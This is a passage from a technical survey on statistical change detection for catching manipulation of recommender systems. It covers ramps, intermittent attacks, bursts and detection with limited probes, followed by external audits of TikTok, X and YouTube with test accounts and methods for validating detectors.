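Suppose the shop's adversary shifts two points for 2,000 recommendations and five points after that. The first stage produces 0.0024 nats per recommendation, or 4.8 in total. Accumulating the remaining 9 nats takes about 640 recommendations in the second stage, so the total delay is about 2,640. The statistic of a CUSUM tuned only to five points tends to fall during the first stage, so detection then takes the full 980 recommendations in the second stage, for a total delay of 2,980.

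To use the evidence from both stages, the operator can run the "dynamic CUSUM" that Zou and colleagues analyze. It keeps one sum per stage:

1. The first sum is an ordinary CUSUM for the two-point shift.
2. To update the second sum, the operator takes the largest of zero, the first sum and the second sum from the previous step, and adds the log-likelihood ratio for the five-point shift.
3. The alarm sounds when either sum passes the threshold.

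The second sum can therefore continue from the current value of the first, and the operator does not have to guess when the second stage began. However, false alarms are harder to control. If one stage makes half of all outcomes more likely and the other stage makes the other half more likely, every observation is evidence for one of the two, and the larger sum never returns to zero. Zou and colleagues prove a lower bound on γ only for cases where both sums return to zero quickly enough when there is no attack.

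They also propose a weighted version, for which γ is always at least half of e^h, where h is the threshold. This version deducts a small amount at every step of the first stage and a larger amount, once, for moving to the second. In the shop's example, the deductions total at least 8.6 nats at any setting, more than the 4.8 nats that the first stage provides, so the operator would do better to ignore the first stage. The deductions become negligible only as γ and the length of the stages go to infinity, which is the case that the optimality theorem covers. The experiments use simulated normal data.

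A ramp can be approximated by many small steps. *Sequentially detecting transitory changes* by Moustakides and Veeravalli (2016) derives an exactly optimal rule, similar to CUSUM, for a change with a transitional phase. According to Zou and colleagues, however, an exact solution was known only for a phase that lasts a single observation. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) uses a more general model in which each observation after the change can have its own distribution. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) drops the assumption that the operator knows these distributions and gives optimal or nearly optimal rules for certain families of possible attacks.

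### How an updating baseline absorbs a ramp

Many operators update the baseline continuously so that the test accounts for seasonal changes. A common method is to use a weighted average of past recommendations, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. If the weighted average age is 1,000 recommendations, the baseline has a memory of 1,000.

Such a baseline lags a steady ramp by a fixed amount, the ramp's slope times the memory. In the example, the slope is five points per 10,000 recommendations, so the gap between the live share and the baseline never exceeds half a point. The baseline's random error is larger, about 0.7 points. Even without this error, the whole ramp would produce only about 1.4 nats, compared with 48 for an operator who kept the old baseline. Once the ramp ends, the baseline catches up within a few thousand recommendations, and the test then treats 15% garden tools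 as normal.

A memory this short also weakens the test against sudden attacks. After a five-point jump, the baseline adapts so quickly that the total evidence reaches only about 7 nats, below the threshold of 9.5.

With a memory of 100,000 recommendations (one day), the baseline hardly moves during the 10,000-recommendation ramp. But a ten-day ramp again produces a gap of at most half a point. A longer memory therefore only means that a ramp must be slower for the baseline to absorb it, and it makes the test slower to adapt to drift unrelated to manipulation.

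### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is a frozen reference that recent data can't alter. All the evidence from the ramp then remains visible, but so does every seasonal change. The operator can use an updating baseline for everyday monitoring and the frozen one to check how far the updating one has moved. If it has moved by several points in a month, someone should find out why. A trusted copy or a protected control group, as described earlier, can help distinguish an attack from a seasonal change.

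With a frozen reference, the operator still has to decide how far back to look. The window-limited likelihood ratio test described earlier fits a constant shift, which is the wrong model for a ramp but still works well. The best starting point leaves out the first third of the ramp so far, when the shift was smallest. The evidence since then is 8/27 × D1 × t³/W², which is 89% of what an operator who knew the ramp would have. Because evidence grows with the cube of time, the delay is only about 4% longer.

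The window has to be long enough, however. Wang and Xie's minimum of ln γ / D1 gives 980 recommendations for the sudden five-point attack. In a ramp, 980 recommendations produce 13.8 nats only if nearly all of them come after the shift has reached its full size. The table gives the first-order delays for the 10,000-recommendation ramp:

| Baseline | Window and model | Recommendations until the evidence reaches 13.8 nats |
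|---|---|---|
| Frozen | known ramp | 6,600 |
| Frozen | constant shift, windows up to 5,000 | 6,900 |
| Frozen | constant shift, windows up to 980 | 11,000 |
| Memory of 100,000 | known ramp | 6,700 |
| Memory of 1,000 | known ramp | never (1.4 nats in total) |

These are calculations for the shop and leave out the higher threshold that a test needs when it fits the shift to the data.

Shin and colleagues point out that the best window for a given γ depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know. The operator can run several window lengths at once, such as 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000. The lengths don't have to match the ramp closely. After 7,000 recommendations, the window of 3,000 still contains 89% of the evidence in the best window. Averaging one e-detector for each of the five windows keeps the false-alarm guarantee and loses at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats,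 of evidence compared with the best of the five. This loss adds about 115 recommendations to the delay for the sudden attack and about 4% to the delay for the ramp.

An operator who expects a particular pattern, such as a rise followed by a fall, can sum the log-likelihood ratios for that pattern over a moving window. *Sequential Detection of an Arbitrary Transient Change Profile by the FMA Test* gives a false-alarm bound for this method that holds for any pattern of known, finite length.

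### Changes that two-window detectors cannot see

Many drift detectors compare a window of recent data with a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes such a detector misses even with unlimited data. The answer depends only on the windows, provided that the detector's measure of distance is zero only for identical distributions:

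| Reference window | Changes that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Slides along just behind the current window | patterns that repeat with a period equal to the window length |
| Stays fixed at the start | repeating patterns with the same average as the reference |
| Starts at the beginning and grows | any change that is over before the first comparison, if the average then stays the same |

In each case, the two windows contain different data with the same average distribution. A detector that moves forward in whole blocks can also miss changes that begin and end within one block.

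Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on streams of 1,000 artificial observations, with a current window of 100, and repeated each experiment 500 times. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, which should be close to zero if the detector finds the change. For a repeating pattern, the detector with a growing reference gave values of 0.00, while the one with a sliding reference gave values mostly between 0.27 and 0.39. For a stream that varied only during the first 100 observations, the results were reversed. The theory's predictions were right in all but one case.

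These blind spots are limited in the shop's case. Against a clean fixed reference, an attack can go undetected only if garden tools lose as much exposure in one part of each window as they gain in another, which leaves the adversary with no overall gain. With sliding windows, a repeating attack can go undetected only if it was already running when monitoring began. If it starts later and raises the average share, the first attacked window will differ from the clean one before it.

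The theorem also treats absorption differently. With two sliding windows, a ramp always leaves a small gap between them, so a detector with unlimited data would detect it. The half-point gap in the shop is hard to see only because the shop makes a limited number of recommendations.

Combining a detector that uses a sliding reference with one that uses a growing reference removes both blind spots in theory, because a repeating pattern can't also stay constant after the reference period unless it never changes. Hinder and colleagues also found that detectors that look for any change within a single window, such as the scanning test described earlier, don't have this weakness.

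It can be useful for a detector to miss regular changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a drinking-water network using pressure readings. Their detector flagged weekends when it compared one-day windows, but mainly the leak when it compared one-week windows, because both windows then contained the same days of the week. A shop can also compare whole weeks to avoid flagging weekends, but it may then miss an attack that has followed a weekly pattern from the start.

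### Attacks that switch on and off

When an attack affects only some recommendations, CUSUM rises during the attacked ones and falls during the rest. If a fraction f is under attack, the mean step is

f × D1 − (1 − f) × D0

In the four-category example, D1 is 0.0141 and D0 is 0.0129, so the mean step is negative when f is below about 48%. The sum can still reach the threshold by chance, but the delay then grows exponentially rather than linearly with the threshold.

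Tuning the test to the average shift solves most of this problem. An attack of five points on a quarter of recommendations raises the overall share by 1.25 points. Since the divergence depends on the square of the shift, D1 for the average is about f² times the original, and the first-order delay is about 1/f² times as long. The next table uses the more accurate formulas with γ at one million and assumes that the attacked recommendations are spread evenly through the log:

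| Share of recommendations under attack | Mean step of the five-point test | Average delay of the five-point test | Average delay of a test tuned to the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.0141 | 600 | 600 |
| 75% | +0.0073 | 1,030 | 980 |
| 50% | +0.0006 | 2,900 | 1,900 |
| 25% | −0.0061 | 26,000 | 6,200 |
| 10% | −0.0102 | 200,000 | 26,000 |

The delays in the last column grow more slowly than 1/f² because tests for smaller shifts have lower thresholds. As with small constant attacks, the operator can run tests for several sizes of shift at once, so it doesn't need to know f.

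An operator who knows when the attack is likely to be active can shorten the delay further. If the adversary promotes garden tools only in the evening, a separate CUSUM for evening recommendations gains the full 0.0141 nats at each step. The delay, counted over all recommendations, is then only 1/f times the original. The same applies to attacks on one type of device or one region. Each separate test needs a higher threshold, however.

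### Single bursts

A single burst leaves no later evidence to collect. At an average gain of 0.0141 nats, the five-point test needs about 670 recommendations to climb from zero to its threshold of 9.5. Chance variation and restarts bring many alarms forward, so the odds of detection are already about even for a burst of 560. The chances below come from a rough approximation:

| Length of the burst | Chance of an alarm during the burst |
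|---|---|
| 300 | 7% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 670 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

The sum drifts back towards zero after a short burst, but each new burst gives the operator another chance to catch the attack. With a 7% chance of detection per burst, an alarm comes after about 14 bursts on average.

This matters more when traffic is low. The shop makes 670 recommendations in about ten minutes, so few promotions would be short enough to escape detection. But a segment with 50 recommendations a day takes nearly two weeks to reach 670, so the test will probably miss a promotion there that lasts only a week.

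### The probability of missing a change

Average detection delay is a poor measure for short attacks because it gives partial credit for alarms that come too late to help. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) objects that minimizing the average still permits arbitrarily long delays. Researchers who study transient changes therefore require detection within L observations. In *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes*, Nikiforov, Fillatre and Guépié count an alarm raised after the signal has disappeared as a miss. They developed a test for this problem and applied it to drinking-water networks.

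Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, state the criterion as two probabilities:

- **The miss probability** is the chance that no alarm sounds within L observations of the start, given no earlier alarm, for the least favourable starting point.
- **The false-alarm probability** is the chance of an alarm within a period of m observations when there is no change, for the least favourable period.

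The aim is to minimize the probability of missing an attack by the deadline while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a limit α. For a deadline of one observation, the best test uses only the latest observation. Egea-Roca and colleagues say the best test for longer deadlines is still an open question. Their preferred candidate is the finite moving average test, which, unlike CUSUM, never restarts. It adds up the last L log-likelihood ratios and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

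For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, its miss probability is at most

Φ(z − θ√L)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a normal variable exceeds with a probability of about α/m. For example, satellite navigation systems must warn a pilot of a fault within six seconds, with readings once a second. The rules allow a false-alarm probability of 0.00002 in 150 seconds and a miss probability of 0.0008. The moving average test meets these limits for faults of at least 3.4 standard deviations. A test that works through separate blocks of three readings needs at least 4.7.

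The formula also gives a rough estimate of the burst length needed for detection at the shop. For normal data θ² is twice the divergence, so θ√L becomes √(2 × D1 × L). If the chance of a false alarm is one in a million per recommendation, z is 4.75, and a guaranteed 90% chance of detection requires a burst of about 1,300 recommendations. The actual requirement will be lower, because the bound does not account for the overlap between neighbouring windows.

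The block test can be useful when data arrive in batches. Egea-Roca and colleagues show that when false alarms must be very rare, the best block length is half the deadline. An attack may start partway through a block, and shorter blocks allow the next full block to finish before the deadline. At such low false-alarm rates, the block test uses only half as much information as the moving average.

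### Choosing a test for an unknown duration

The moving average requires the operator to choose a duration. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) warns that it seems sensitive to a mismatch between the window and the actual change. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, derive three tests from the same principle, which is to pick the start and end of the change that best explain the data:

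- If the operator knows nothing about the duration, the result is ordinary CUSUM.
- If it knows an upper limit, the result is a CUSUM that looks back no further than that limit.
- If it knows the exact duration, the result is the moving average.

The first result holds even though CUSUM assumes a permanent change. A temporary change that has already ended would have produced its strongest evidence at its last observation, and CUSUM would have raised the alarm by then if that evidence was sufficient.

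The risk of a false alarm can be high at particular times even when γ is long. Sokolov and colleagues therefore limit a different quantity at every point in time, the probability of a false alarm in the next m observations given none so far.

In their simulations, the mean rose by one standard deviation for between five and ten observations. That is 2.5 to 5 nats of evidence, about as much as a five-point attack on the shop produces in 180 to 350 recommendations. The moving average in the table includes their adjustment to the first few thresholds, which allows an alarm before the first window is full:

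| Chance of a false alarm in ten observations | CUSUM | CUSUM with limited window | Adjusted moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| 1% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 6% | 6% |

The entries are average chances of detecting the change before it ends. The false-alarm limit affects the chance of detection far more than the choice of test does. With the strictest limit, the limited window raises that chance only from 3% to 6%. Changes that lasted seven to 15 observations were considerably easier to detect, and the tests again performed similarly. Sokolov and colleagues recommend setting the window to the change's longest plausible duration for the limited-window CUSUM and to its shortest for the moving average.

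*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* extends the theory to separate episodes, each of which gives the operator a new chance to raise the alarm in time. The test is a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure that sums likelihood ratios only over starting points within the last L observations. Its threshold varies with the recent data because waiting is less attractive when most of the evidence is about to drop out of the window than when it has only just arrived.

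The paper proves that this rule is exactly optimal for an average chance of success. For the worst-case criteria with deadlines of two or more observations, it proves only an upper limit on what any test can achieve. The varying threshold also looks impractical for the shop to compute, because it depends on the last L − 1 likelihood ratios, which is 499 ratios for a deadline of 500 recommendations. A constant threshold is nearly optimal in the worst case if the deadline is well above ln γ / D1, which is 980 recommendations here. CUSUM catches about 90% of bursts of that length, so the constant-threshold result adds little for the short bursts that are hardest to detect.

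All these results assume independent observations, and none of the experiments uses recommender data. The operator can also search the log after the fact, when there is no deadline. *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes* (Baron and Malov, 2021) gives methods for estimating when each temporary change starts and ends. A retrospective search can't prevent the harm, but it can use the normal data on both sides of a burst and show whether the suspicious periods share a seller, a product or a time of day.

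## Detecting a change from outside the platform

An outside auditor cannot see the platform's log, so must collect recommendations with test accounts, choosing which kinds of account, search terms or regions to probe. Suppose an auditor of the shop can collect 1,000 recommendations a day, counting each as one probe. The shop logs a hundred times as many.

### An attack on one segment in 50

Suppose the shop's customers fall into 50 equal segments, all with the same known baseline, and the adversary moves five percentage points from kitchenware to garden tools in only one. An auditor who happened to probe only that segment would gain 0.0141 nats per probe. With γ at one million probes, CUSUM would raise the alarm after about 600 probes, or 14 hours.

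If the auditor spreads the probes evenly, 49 out of 50 go to segments where nothing has changed. The useful evidence per probe falls by a factor of 50, to 0.00028 nats, so a separate CUSUM for each segment takes about 30,000 probes to detect the attack. The thresholds can stay at 9.5 because each probe updates only one of the 50 sums.

Pooling all the probes in one test dilutes the evidence more than 2,000-fold, just as a targeted attack was almost undetectable in the operator's overall log. The auditor should therefore record which segment each probe came from.

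The auditor can do better with a simple change, which is to follow up the first signal. The auditor runs CUSUM in one segment, stays there while the sum is above zero, and moves to the next segment when it returns to zero. A visit to an unaffected segment lasts about five probes, so a full round takes about 250. Each visit to the attacked segment has about a 6% chance of continuing until the alarm, so the auditor needs 16 visits on average, using about 3,900 probes elsewhere and 600 in the attacked segment. Without an attack, the sum behaves like a single CUSUM, so γ remains one million.

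| Strategy | Average delay in probes | Time at 1,000 probes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all segments | 220,000 | 7 months |
| Spread probes evenly, one test per segment | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Stay while the sum is above zero | 4,500 | 4.5 days |
| Probe only the attacked segment | 600 | 14 hours |

These calculations assume a baseline that the auditor may never have. Estimating a usable baseline for four categories took 20,000 clean recommendations. If each of the 50 segments has its own baseline, the auditor would need a million probes, which would take nearly three years. In practice, an auditor has to look for larger shifts or compare accounts on the same day, much as the operator did with a control group.

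### Bandit quickest change detection

*Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) studies the general problem. In the bandit setting, the observer chooses one probe at each step and sees only that probe's result. The observer knows the baseline for every probe and has a finite list of possible changes, but doesn't know which change will occur or when. The probability of a false alarm before step m must be at most α.

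For α up to 10%, they prove that the expected delay for a change at the first step is at least the smaller of

ln(1/α) / (20 Dmax) and m/2

where Dmax is the divergence produced by the most informative probe. To raise the alarm often during an attack but rarely without one, the observer needs total evidence proportional to ln(1/α), and no choice of probes yields more than Dmax per step. An observer who seldom raises the alarm before step m will have a delay of at least m/2. The constant 20 makes the bound very cautious. With α at 5%, it says only that the auditor of the shop needs at least 11 probes.

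The bound implies that the observer should find the most informative probe quickly and then keep using it. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm, called ε-GCD, does this as follows:

1. For each possible change, keep two CUSUM sums, one for exploring and one for deciding.
2. With a small probability ε, choose a probe at random and use its result to update the exploring sums.
3. Otherwise, find the change with the largest exploring sum, use the probe that would reveal that change fastest, and update the deciding sums.
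4. Raise the alarm when any deciding sum reaches ln β, where β is m times the number of possible changes, divided by α.

The average delay is at most

8 ln β / ((1 − ε) Dmax) + learning time

The learning time is how long the algorithm takes to settle on the right probe. It doesn't depend on the false-alarm limit, so it becomes unimportant as false alarms become rarer. When false alarms are rare and only one of d streams changes, the algorithm detects the change about d times faster than evenly spread probes would.

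This guarantee doesn't help much in planning an audit. For the 50 segments, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 days and ε at 0.2, the first term is about 12,200 probes. The bound on the learning time grows as d⁵/(ε⁴δ⁸), where δ is the size of the change in standard deviations. For an attack as small as the one on the shop, this expression is around 10¹⁷ before multiplying by any constants. Gopalan and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the bound.

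The simulations are more informative. One of several locations changed at step 40, and its average reading rose by 1, with a noise variance of 0.5. The researchers set ε to 0.2 and averaged over 5,000 runs:

| Locations | Observer who knows where to look | ε-GCD | ε-GCD using all data to explore | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 98 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 129 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 163 | 616 |
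| 25 | 31 | 253 | 191 | 764 |

(The paper labels these figures stopping times, but 30 would then fall before the change, so they must be delays.)

With n locations, random probing takes about n times as long as informed probing, as the theory predicts. The algorithm is about three times as fast as random probing for every number of locations tested. Gopalan and colleagues describe it as close to optimal, which seems generous because it takes eight times as long as the informed observer with 25 locations. The algorithm's delay also varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 216 steps for 25 locations.

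They also tested it on sound recordings from four industrial machines, one of which developed a fault. The algorithm did nearly as well as the informed observer, perhaps because it had only four machines to check. They did not test it on a recommender, where an auditor would also have to list the possible attacks and know how each would affect each type of account.

### Choosing when to probe

An auditor who watches only one segment can save effort by probing less often while nothing looks wrong. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) analyze such a rule for a change whose exact form is unknown. They tune CUSUM to the least favourable distribution in a set of possible attacks, as in the robust tests described earlier, and let the sum fall somewhat below zero. While the sum is negative, the auditor stops probing and adds a small constant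 μ to it at each step. Probing resumes when the sum returns to zero.

A threshold of ln γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ for any value of μ, so the observer can choose μ to limit how many observations are used. Setting μ to about b/(1 − b) × D0 uses at most a fraction b of the observations before an attack. The detection delay still grows as ln γ / D1 for large γ, where D1 is the divergence of the least favourable attack. The proof assumes independent observations and continuous likelihood ratios, but likelihood ratios computed from category counts are not continuous.

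For the shop, probing at one step in ten gives a μ of 0.0014, so a kitchen product that takes the sum 0.13 below zero stops the probing for about 93 steps. With γ at one million steps, the five-point attack takes roughly 1,100 steps to detect. Probing at every tenth step regardless of the results requires the same amount of probing but takes about 4,400 steps to detect the attack. Hou and colleagues report that on public health data about the onset of a pandemic, the version that skips observations did nearly as well as the one that uses them all.

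Their rule determines when to probe but doesn't choose which segment to probe. An auditor with many segments can use the steps when the rule skips one segment to probe others, which is essentially what the rule for 50 segments does.

### Test accounts as measuring instruments

Both theories assume that a probe gives comparable results until an attack begins. A test account, often called a sock puppet, doesn't automatically meet this condition because the recommender learns from everything the account does.

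A user's recommendations can change sharply without anyone tampering with the recommender. *Алгоритмы TikTok подвергли критике после эксперимента с подростковыми аккаунтами*, a report by the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz on an experiment covered by WIRED, describes an extreme example. Researchers registered six TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds and imitated an interest in fitness and appearance. In the second hour, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm as in the first. A sequential test on these feeds would have raised an alarm.

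A feed can also change when a user stops doing something. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used their own accounts to signal to TikTok that they did not want certain topics. Once the accounts stopped sending these signals, many of their feeds filled up with those topics again.

The safest design is to run the same script on a new account each time, so that accounts from different weeks have the same history. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each test account only once and ran the browsers on machines physically in the country. It recorded homepage recommendations, search results, autoplay videos and sidebar suggestions separately, which also helps an auditor find where a change occurred.

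It also helps to check which segment the platform has placed an account in, because an auditor may otherwise be probing the wrong one. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained accounts on partisan channels, then examined the videos recommended to those accounts to confirm the political leaning TikTok had inferred, before comparing how it ordered comments for each group.

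### Studies that date a change in reach

Researchers have used change-point methods on real platforms, mostly to analyze views and reposts after the fact. The study of Musk's account on X is the closest to the tests described here because it used CUSUM. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers applied CUSUM to each engagement measure to find when it changed. They estimated, using difference-in-differences, that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the increase for the comparison accounts.

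Graham and Andrejevic (2024) report that the other prominent political accounts also rose considerably:

| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's rise relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column divides Musk's growth factor by that of the others (2.38/1.57 for views). His advantage was largest in views, the measure closest to what a recommender controls, but a surge of casual curiosity could produce the same pattern.

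In a second phase, the researchers examined popular Republican and Democratic accounts and found a break on 14 July in all types of engagement. They interpreted this as a platform-wide change, but the attempted assassination of Trump the day before could also have increased interest in both parties' accounts. Republican accounts gained more views than Democratic ones after the break, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets.

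The study analysed data from 1 January to 25 October 2024 retrospectively, so it does not show how quickly a live test would have raised an alarm or how often it would have been wrong. The researchers also chose the date from the jump in Musk's engagement and then measured his gain from that date, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Because X restricted data access, they could not be sure they had every post.

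A similar analysis in Germany reached a different conclusion. HIIG's *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk's attention on X?* (2025), by Sami Nenno and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, examined the reach of Weidel, whom Musk had publicly supported. They tested whether one trend line or two better fit her view counts, and found a break on 16 December 2024. Her average rose from almost 140,000 views per post to almost 790,000.

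Nenno and Lorenz-Spreen then tracked individual posts over 36 hours. They found that views jumped shortly after Musk retweeted a post, and found no similar jumps for four other German politicians. They concluded that his retweets, mentions and public conversation with Weidel had probably increased her reach. They found no evidence of a change to the algorithm in her favour, but did not rule one out.

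The date fits this explanation imperfectly. The break came on the day Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a confidence vote, four days before Musk posted that only the AfD, Weidel's party, could save Germany. Some of Weidel's later posts had 15 or 24 million views, and a few such posts can shift a fitted break by several days. Snapshots were also less frequent before 10 January. A change-point estimate from such data should include a range of plausible dates, because otherwise a coincidence with a single event can look more convincing than it is.

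Users complained of political censorship on TikTok after a group of American investors took over its US business on 22 January 2026. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics examined public posts and total views by keyword. Their analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to KIOS's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Posts about immigration raids and two fatal shootings in Minneapolis fell to almost zero on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars. Posting recovered about a day later. This pattern fits TikTok's explanation of a server outage much better than political suppression.

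A test on each topic's share of views, instead of its total, would have been largely unaffected by an outage that hit every topic equally. But neither shares nor totals by keyword would reveal a swap of anti-Trump posts for pro-Trump posts containing the same words. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, told Allyn (2026) that subtle changes are "nearly impossible to detect" without more extensive data. TikTok said that it had not changed its algorithm since the takeover, but EMARKETER's *Trust in TikTok's growth and algorithm sways after US transition* reports a plan to retrain it on American data. Retraining could set off a test even without manipulation.

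### Audits that measure recommendations

Test accounts record what the recommender showed, which avoids the main weakness of engagement data. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks. They used most of the accounts to watch up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then whatever TikTok recommended for six days. A control group skipped the first day. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content aligned with their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side.

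In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim and colleagues compared groups of accounts over the same period instead of looking for a change point. A constant bias already present when the study began would appear in their comparison but not in a test for change. They analyzed the data after collecting it, so the audit could not have raised an alarm during collection.

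The same weekly design could supply data for a sequential test. The 323 usable runs produced 284,093 recommendations, or about 10,500 a week from 12 accounts. If these were independent, the 600 recommendations needed to detect the five-point attack would arrive in less than half a day. If recommendations to the same account were so similar that each account counted as only one observation a week, collecting 600 would take almost a year. The true time lies between these, so an auditor may gain more from extra accounts than from longer sessions.

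Other audits have used similar numbers of accounts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, monitored X's recommendations with 120 accounts for six weeks before the 2024 election. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, used about 200 accounts to compare what TikTok showed to people with different interests. Both audits measured recommendations directly, but neither was designed to determine when they changed.

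### When the platform recognizes the auditor

Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts paused for an hour after every ten videos to avoid TikTok's bot detection. They also used false GPS locations and connected through servers in the states where they claimed to be. TikTok still shut some of them down. These shutdowns, internet outages and the researchers' requirements for comparable pairs reduced 567 runs to 323. The researchers had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but had to stop when TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024.

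Losing accounts disrupts an audit, but the auditor notices it. A platform could also recognize test accounts and keep showing them normal recommendations while manipulating everyone else's, which would be harder to notice. The TikTok audit is evidence of blocking, but not of this deception.

The calculations for intermittent attacks can also be used to estimate the effect of deception by the platform. If the platform recognized half of the test accounts and the auditor couldn't tell which, the delay for the five-point attack would rise from 600 probes to about 1,900. The delay would be about 26,000 probes if the platform recognized nine out of ten accounts, and the auditor would never detect the attack if it recognized them all.

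A platform can also cause a false alarm if it starts to give suspected bots a different feed, because the test accounts' recommendations will change even though those of real users do not. Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests* reports a related objection from TikTok to Ibrahim and colleagues' study, that an "artificial experiment with fake accounts" does not reflect how people use the app. This objection is weaker against a comparison between two groups of equally artificial accounts than against claims about how much political content real users saw.

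Recommendations donated by real users provide a useful check. The Good Authority researchers, for example, invited TikTok users to share theirs. A platform can't easily single out these users unless it knows who has volunteered. But volunteers are not a random sample, their interests change, and each sees only a small part of the system. An auditor can compare donated feeds with those of test accounts in the same segment. If the feeds start to diverge, the platform may be treating the test accounts differently.

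Platforms can also give researchers data directly, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires large ones to provide some access. Such data need the same scrutiny as test accounts. In *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran 11 queries weekly for six months through YouTube's official search tool for developers. Identical queries returned different videos over time. The number of videos the tool could find from a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on YouTube. An auditor who compared old videos with new ones could mistake this drop for a change in the recommender. Collecting every video at the same age, such as one week after publication, would remove much of that effect, but not the inconsistency between identical queries.

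## Testing the detector and interpreting an alarm

Most of the delays and false-alarm rates given so far come from formulas that assume independent recommendations and a known baseline. An operator should measure both on its own system before it relies on an alarm. A full test has four stages:

1. Replay clean logs and count the false alarms.
2. Insert simulated attacks at random times and record how long each one runs before the alarm.
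3. Repeat this at several thresholds, and plot the delay and the harm done before detection against γ.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 with attacks designed by someone who knows the detector.

### Counting false alarms

A long mean time to false alarm takes an enormous amount of data to measure. As mentioned earlier, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponential. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, showed that its standard deviation also approaches its mean as the threshold rises, so an average over n false alarms has a relative error of about 1/√n:

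| False alarms observed | Error in the estimate of γ | Recommendations needed if γ is one million | Time at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 10 million | 100 days |
| 100 | 10% | 100 million | 2.7 years |
| 400 | 5% | 400 million | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10 billion | 270 years |

Beyond the first row or two, the operator has to simulate. Cutting the simulated runs short doesn't save any work. An exponential waiting time is memoryless, so 1,000 runs of 100,000 recommendations give as much information as 100 runs that each continue until the alarm.

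As calculated earlier, a log without a false alarm shows only that γ is probably at least a third of the log's length, which is 100,000 recommendations for three days of the shop's log. Averaging only the runs that ended in an alarm underestimates γ. If runs stop after at most 300,000 recommendations and the true γ is one million, that average is about 143,000.

The probability of a false alarm within a fixed horizon is easier to estimate. *gridcp* (2026) describes a Python package that sets thresholds by simulation for either kind of guarantee. Its example simulates 100,000 streams without a change to set a threshold with a 5% probability of a false alarm over 100 observations. With that many streams, the standard error of an estimated 5% rate is about 0.07 percentage points. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) uses 1,000 simulated datasets, which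 would give a standard error of about 0.7 points for the same rate.

Each simulated run should also include estimating the baseline. *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models* (2024) warns that run lengths may fall short of their target when training data are limited. *Modeling and detecting change in temporal networks* (2016) points out that two practitioners who estimate the baseline from different samples get different values of γ, and it reports the average over 1,000 simulated runs. An average can hide how low γ falls for an operator with a poor estimate, like the one in the earlier example whose one-point error cut γ from a million to 50,000. The operator should therefore also look at the worst tenth of the simulated baselines.

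Simulation can also fail when a single statistic combines many streams. *Large-Scale Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection via Shrinkage Post-Change Estimation* (2013) simulated a Shiryaev–Roberts-type statistic 2,500 times without a change. In theory, its mean at step 500 is 500, but with 100 streams it was close to 1 in most runs, because the mean depends on extremely rare large values. Raising the number of runs to 10,000 hardly helped. For such statistics, a proven bound like the e-detector's is safer than a simulated threshold.

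### Inserting attacks

The operator simulates the five-point attack in the four-category example by picking a random step in a clean log and replacing one in eight kitchen products with a garden tool from then on. This preserves the real log's daily pattern and most of the dependence between recommendations. The operator should also test the worst case, in which the attack begins when the CUSUM is at zero.

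Measuring the delay takes far less data than measuring γ. The delay has a standard deviation of roughly 270 recommendations, so averaging it over 100 inserted attacks gives a standard error of about 27.

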